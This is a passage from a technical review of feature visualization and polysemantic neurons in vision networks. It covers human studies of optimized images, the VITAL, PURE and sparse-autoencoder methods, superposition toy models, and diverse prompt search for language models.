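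The experiment covered 18 units, with 50 online participants in each of five groups. Participants who saw optimized images were right 67% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 68%). Those who saw photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and optimized images were right 66% to 67% of the time, and those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Optimized images therefore improved accuracy by about seven percentage points, no more than photographs did. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, without looking at any reference images, gave 63% accuracy.

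In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the largest experiment, in which participants again chose between two photographs. They tested 767 units in nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. Optimized images helped less in all seven models for which the team made them. The team made none for the other two models, both vision transformers, because it found no method of visualizing them that it could justify.

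In the main task, one photograph was among the most activating in the dataset and the other among the least. For ResNet-50 and CLIP's version of it, the team made the task slightly harder by choosing less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy then fell close to chance with optimized images and dropped sharply with natural references too.

Some of the drop may come from facets that none of the nine optimized images showed, since ordinary optimization tends to miss the weaker ones. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder photographs should show the same behaviour as the easy ones, because the distribution of a unit's activations has a single smooth peak, with no separate bump at the top. But several kinds of picture can activate a neuron to overlapping degrees and still produce one smooth peak.

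None of the three experiments compares images made with the diversity term to images made without it. They test the whole method, so they don't show whether the term helped or hindered participants. The 2023 images are especially hard to judge, because the team's rule for setting the weight may have favoured variety over clarity. A direct test would keep the same task and show each participant nine images, but for half of the participants the images would come from nine separate runs with the weight set to zero.

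Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic doubt about optimized images in *Don't trust your eyes*. They altered a network so that its optimized images showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than half a percentage point. They also studied images optimized for the class neurons of an unaltered InceptionV1. In the first two thirds of its layers, photographs of crocodiles produced activations no more similar to those from optimized crocodile images than to those from photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Because the diversity term compares optimized images by their activations in one layer, the differences it measures may not correspond to differences between photographs.

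### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaced activation maximization with an objective that has no diversity term. The method starts from about 50 reference images, which are photographs of the class for a class neuron, and small patches of photographs that activate the neuron strongly for a hidden neuron. It changes an image until the activations in each channel have the same distribution as in the reference images. It compares the distributions by sorting each channel's activations by size and penalizing the differences. Like the Gram matrix, this technique comes from style transfer and ignores where in the image the activations occur. For hidden neurons, the method also weights each activation by its contribution to the neuron, so that grass behind a bird doesn't enter the image just because it appears in many of the photographs.

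VITAL gets its variety from clusters of real images. In one test, the team divided the training photographs of a class into ten clusters and made one image for each, using the 50 photographs nearest the cluster's centre. The images stayed spread across the class instead of converging. For a hidden neuron, the team clusters 1,000 patches. The method resembles that of Nguyen and colleagues, who used cluster averages in 2016 as the starting point for the search, but VITAL uses real images to guide the whole search. Because it relies on these images, VITAL can't reveal a facet that is missing from the dataset.

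Görgün and colleagues tested their images on 42 people, using a version of the 2021 task with covered photographs. For nine hidden neurons, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with 2017-style optimization. No group saw photographs as references, so the study doesn't show whether VITAL does better than reference photographs, which matched or beat optimized images in the earlier experiments. In a separate study, 58 people rated how well optimized images for hidden neurons matched real image patches that activate those neurons. VITAL scored much higher than MACO, but this measure favours VITAL because it optimizes images to resemble such patches.

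*DUNE* (2026) also looks for variety in real images, by collecting the image regions that activate a unit most strongly and searching them for separate concepts. Including more regions brings in weaker activations and may reveal more of what the unit responds to. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) states that feature visualization was not designed to show several concepts at once, but this claim overlooks the diversity term. The paper instead changes the network, splitting a channel that responds to unrelated concepts into several channels that the user can visualize one at a time.

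## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, and the idea of superposition

A neuron that responds to footballs, golf balls and tennis balls is multifaceted, because the balls look different but belong to one idea. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is polysemantic, because nothing obvious connects the two. Both kinds of neuron can produce a varied batch of optimized images, so someone has to judge whether the things in the images belong together.

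### "Something underwater"

Nguyen and colleagues found this judgement difficult in 2016. Their images for one fc6 neuron in CaffeNet seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the neuron most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks.

They offered two explanations, which could both be true. The clustering may have put different subjects into one facet, in which case more clusters or a different objective might have separated the turtles from the divers. Or the neuron itself may have combined these subjects, either as an amalgam or as an abstract concept such as "something underwater", because later layers use fc6 neurons to recognize many classes. The team also tried deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace an activation back to the pixels responsible for it, but neither settled the question.

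The neuron is polysemantic if it responds to an amalgam of unrelated things, and multifaceted if it responds to the single concept of being underwater. Testing it on photographs of empty blue water and of turtles on a beach could help show which is true. If the water activates the neuron and the beached turtles don't, the four animals and divers have a simple property in common.

### Cats, foxes and cars

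Unit 55 of mixed4e is harder to explain in this way. Its diverse images in *Feature Visualization* show cats, foxes and cars, and the 2017 team concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. They suggested studying combinations of neurons instead. A layer's activations at one position are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per channel. Each neuron is an axis of this activation space, and a combination of neurons is a direction between the axes. But the team had almost no idea how to choose the right directions. Random directions often looked interpretable, though less often than single neurons did.

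*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses unit 55 as its main example of a polysemantic neuron. The paper says the unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and not to "some subtle shared feature". (Its glossary uses "multifaceted" for both kinds of neuron, so the word doesn't imply there that the facets are related.) Polysemantic neurons were a serious obstacle for Olah and colleagues, who were tracing how neurons in one layer feed those in the next. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

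The argument that unit 55 detects separate things has three premises:

1. The search adds to an image only what raises the neuron's activation.
2. If a property common to cats and cars caused the activation, strongly activating images would show that property, and the search would have no reason to draw recognizable parts of a cat in one place and of a car in another.
3. The images show eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no visible property in common.

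It follows that the unit detects at least two things.

One objection is that the similarity penalty may have created the difference. The penalty can add details that the neuron doesn't need, so the first premise isn't strictly true of images made with it. Photographs aren't affected by the penalty, so if photographs of cars without cats activate the unit about as strongly as photographs of cats do, the penalty can't be the explanation. *Feature Visualization* prints dataset examples next to the optimized images and describes the unit as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies. It doesn't give the activations for those examples, so anyone whose conclusions depend on this unit would need to measure them.

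People may also overlook a property that cats and cars share. For example, a car has two headlights above a grille, roughly where a cat has two eyes above a muzzle. The neuron's response to furry legs counts against this explanation, but there could be other shared properties. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds to toy windmills and dog ears, apparently because both contain triangular shapes. CLIP, which the paper used to judge similarity, put the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, and a person might do the same.

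The network's weights provide some evidence against a hidden common property, which more photographs of cats and cars can't rule out. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no pure car detector, and the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network had separated cars from other things before it mixed them with dogs, a hidden common property is an unlikely reason for the mixing. This evidence concerns other neurons, however. To show the same for unit 55, someone would have to trace its inputs and find that the cat parts and car parts reach it from different neurons.

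Even separate inputs wouldn't prove that two things are unrelated. The same article traces a neuron that detects dog heads in any pose. Left-facing and right-facing heads have separate pathways, which inhibit each other over several layers and then both feed the final neuron. This neuron is multifaceted, yet it combines separate inputs just as a neuron for cats and cars might. The weights can show that a network detects two things separately, but we still have to judge from their meaning whether they belong together.

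### More features than neurons

*Zoom In* calls the spreading of the car signal "superposition" and suggests that it happens because sharing neurons leaves more of them free for other tasks. A later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea into a general hypothesis and showed that superposition occurs in small artificial networks. It treats a feature as a property of the input that the network represents by a direction in activation space. A layer with $n$ neurons can have only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. Using these nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. The interference does little harm if features are sparse,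 meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

Their basic network compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature, $b$ is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When there were five features and $h$ had two numbers, a network trained on features that were usually present represented only the two most important. When the features were sparse (rarely present), the network represented additional features by using directions that were not all perpendicular. Without the ReLU, it never represented more features than $h$ had dimensions.

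For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Let the features be "cat", "car" and "ball", with these directions:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Ball | 0 | −1 |

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. If an image contains only a cat, the activations are (0.87, 0.5). The network reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. With $b$ at zero, this gives 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for each of the others. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the network recovers all three features from two numbers without error.

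If a cat and a car appear together, the activations add up to (0, 1), and the network detects each feature at half strength. If all three features are present, the activations cancel and it detects none of them. When each feature appears independently in 1% of images, two or more coincide in only about 3 images out of 10,000. When each appears in 50%, two or more coincide in half the images, so the arrangement works badly.

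Neuron 2 is polysemantic. Its activation is 0.5 for either a cat or a car, but it does not detect a property they share, and the network can distinguish them only by using neuron 1. An image with both activates neuron 2 twice as strongly as an image with either alone, so ordinary activation maximization would tend to mix the two. A diversity term could separate them into different images, though these would activate the neuron somewhat less.

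Nothing in the toy network distinguishes the two axes from other directions, so any rotation of the triangle would work equally well. A real convolutional layer, however, usually applies a ReLU to each channel, which makes features somewhat more likely to align with single neurons during training. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear which of their results apply to real networks.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

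Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* points out that polysemantic neurons are only suggestive evidence of superposition. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition even when there are only two features and two neurons. Suppose "cat" has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and "car" the direction (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron 2 again responds equally to both, but the directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. No rotation can do that for the triangle, because two dimensions have only two axes.

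Such a mixture can arise by accident. The random weights at the start of training may give one neuron a slight response to two features, and training may then strengthen both. Gupta and Kumar note in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) that regularization and noise during training can also produce polysemantic neurons, even when the network has enough neurons for its features.

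Sometimes the computation itself calls for a mixture. A network can multiply two quantities by using the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

A neuron that computes $(x+y)^2$ activates strongly when either $x$ or $y$ is large. It looks polysemantic to someone who tests $x$ and $y$ separately, although the network represents only two quantities.

Optimized images don't show which of these causes is responsible. In both the triangle and the right-angled pair, neuron 2 responds equally to cats and cars, so a diverse batch would show cats and cars in either case. The images for unit 55 showed that one neuron can respond to things that people can't connect, but the cause depends on how many features the whole layer represents and at what angles, which images for a single neuron don't show.

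### Separating the responses

If features are directions, a researcher can search for the directions instead of starting from neurons. A sparse autoencoder does this by approximating each list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. There are usually several times as many directions as neurons in the layer, and training penalizes or limits the number of features active at once.

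Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained such autoencoders on five early layers of the network that contains unit 55. Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with a stronger sparsity penalty. The double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger, as expected if the neuron combines two features. The result also shows that the features depend on the sparsity penalty, which the experimenter chooses. Gorton presents these splits as examples and doesn't claim to have tested systematically how common they are. Two orientations of a curve are also much more closely related than a cat and a car.

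Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied these autoencoders to layers mixed4a to mixed4e, which include unit 55's layer. The autoencoders learned 16 times as many features as the layer has channels and kept only the 32 most active at each position. The features included animals facing left or right, parts of animals, and particular breeds of dog. The paper examines which branches of the network hold which features and doesn't report how unit 55 splits into features. Bozoukov found the optimized images for features in these layers very abstract and relied on dataset examples to interpret the features.

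Anyone who wants to examine unit 55 with Lucent should check the network first. Gorton found that Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 differed from the original in its normalization layers, which significantly changed its behaviour.

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders for this purpose on newer vision models. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and *ESSI* (2026) addresses how to search the many concepts an autoencoder finds. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes an alternative to optimized images. The method gives a vision model a blank white picture, artificially activates one feature, and has a connected language model describe the picture. Like an optimized image, the description leaves out things that merely appear alongside the feature in photographs.

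Dreyer and colleagues keep the neuron and split its inputs. For each of the 100 photographs that activate neuron $k$ most, they estimate how much every neuron $i$ in the layer below contributes:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

The team computes these contributions by multiplying activation by gradient, as faceted feature visualization does. It then groups photographs with similar contributions and treats each group as a separate "virtual" neuron. One neuron in ResNet-50 split into printed letters and orcas, and another into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. In ResNets of three sizes, the groups were more distinct than those an earlier method made by clustering the layer's activations. Unlike activations, which reflect everything in a photograph, the contributions reflect only what affects the neuron.

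The team used CLIP to split each neuron's photographs into two groups. For a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, the groups were much more uniform than the unsplit set. Most of the other neurons seemed to have a single meaning. This count depends on CLIP's measure of similarity, which had failed for the windmills and dog ears. The clustering also returns as many groups as the user requests, even for a neuron with one meaning, so a split alone doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic.

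Gupta and Kumar tried to measure polysemanticity directly. Their index takes the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most, sorts them into clusters, and multiplies three scores: how well separated the clusters are, how well they match the image labels, and how clearly CLIP can name each one. They compare every score with a random baseline. In ResNet-50, the chance that a real neuron scored higher than a baseline one was 0.987 for the last group of layers and 0.940 for the one before. (The text gives 0.599 for the last group, but this is probably a misprint, since the introduction says about 0.99.)

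Two problems limit how far these figures can be trusted. The baseline for the first score rotates all the patches' CLIP codes together, which leaves the distances between them, and therefore the clusters, unchanged. As described, this baseline can't show whether the clusters arose by chance. The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.42, and changing the text model behind the third score gave a correlation of about 0.21 for that score.

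Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring neurons by replacing the most activating patch of an image. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the neuron's typical range, while one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. Gupta and Kumar take this as evidence that the clusters matter causally. But a neuron that responds strongly to both clusters should respond well to a patch from either, so the drop is puzzling unless the rest of the image also matters. The index may help find neurons worth examining, but it isn't reliable enough to establish that a particular neuron is polysemantic.

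### Diverse prompts for language models

Activation maximization is harder for language models because text consists of separate tokens, which a search can't change gradually. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, used gradients to suggest token replacements and kept the prompts with the best balance of activation and fluency. One neuron in the model Pythia-12B had activations above 5 only for phrases such as "for example", including the misspelling "exmaple". Many other prompts produced activations up to 5, so looking only at the strongest prompts would have hidden part of the neuron's behaviour.

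Their 60 searches for this neuron, each from a different random prompt, reached maximum activations between 2.4 and 10.2. Restarting therefore gave some variety, but only because the searches got stuck in different places. Thompson and colleagues suggested adding a diversity objective, as the 2017 team had done for images. They were especially interested in "mechanistic diversity", meaning prompts that activate the same neuron through different upstream neurons. They left both ideas for future work.

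The contributions $R_i$ from *PURE* suggest one way to measure mechanistic diversity, for images as well as prompts. Two inputs would count as different only if different neurons in lower layers were responsible for the activation. A stray eye that has no effect on the chosen neuron would then not lower the similarity penalty.
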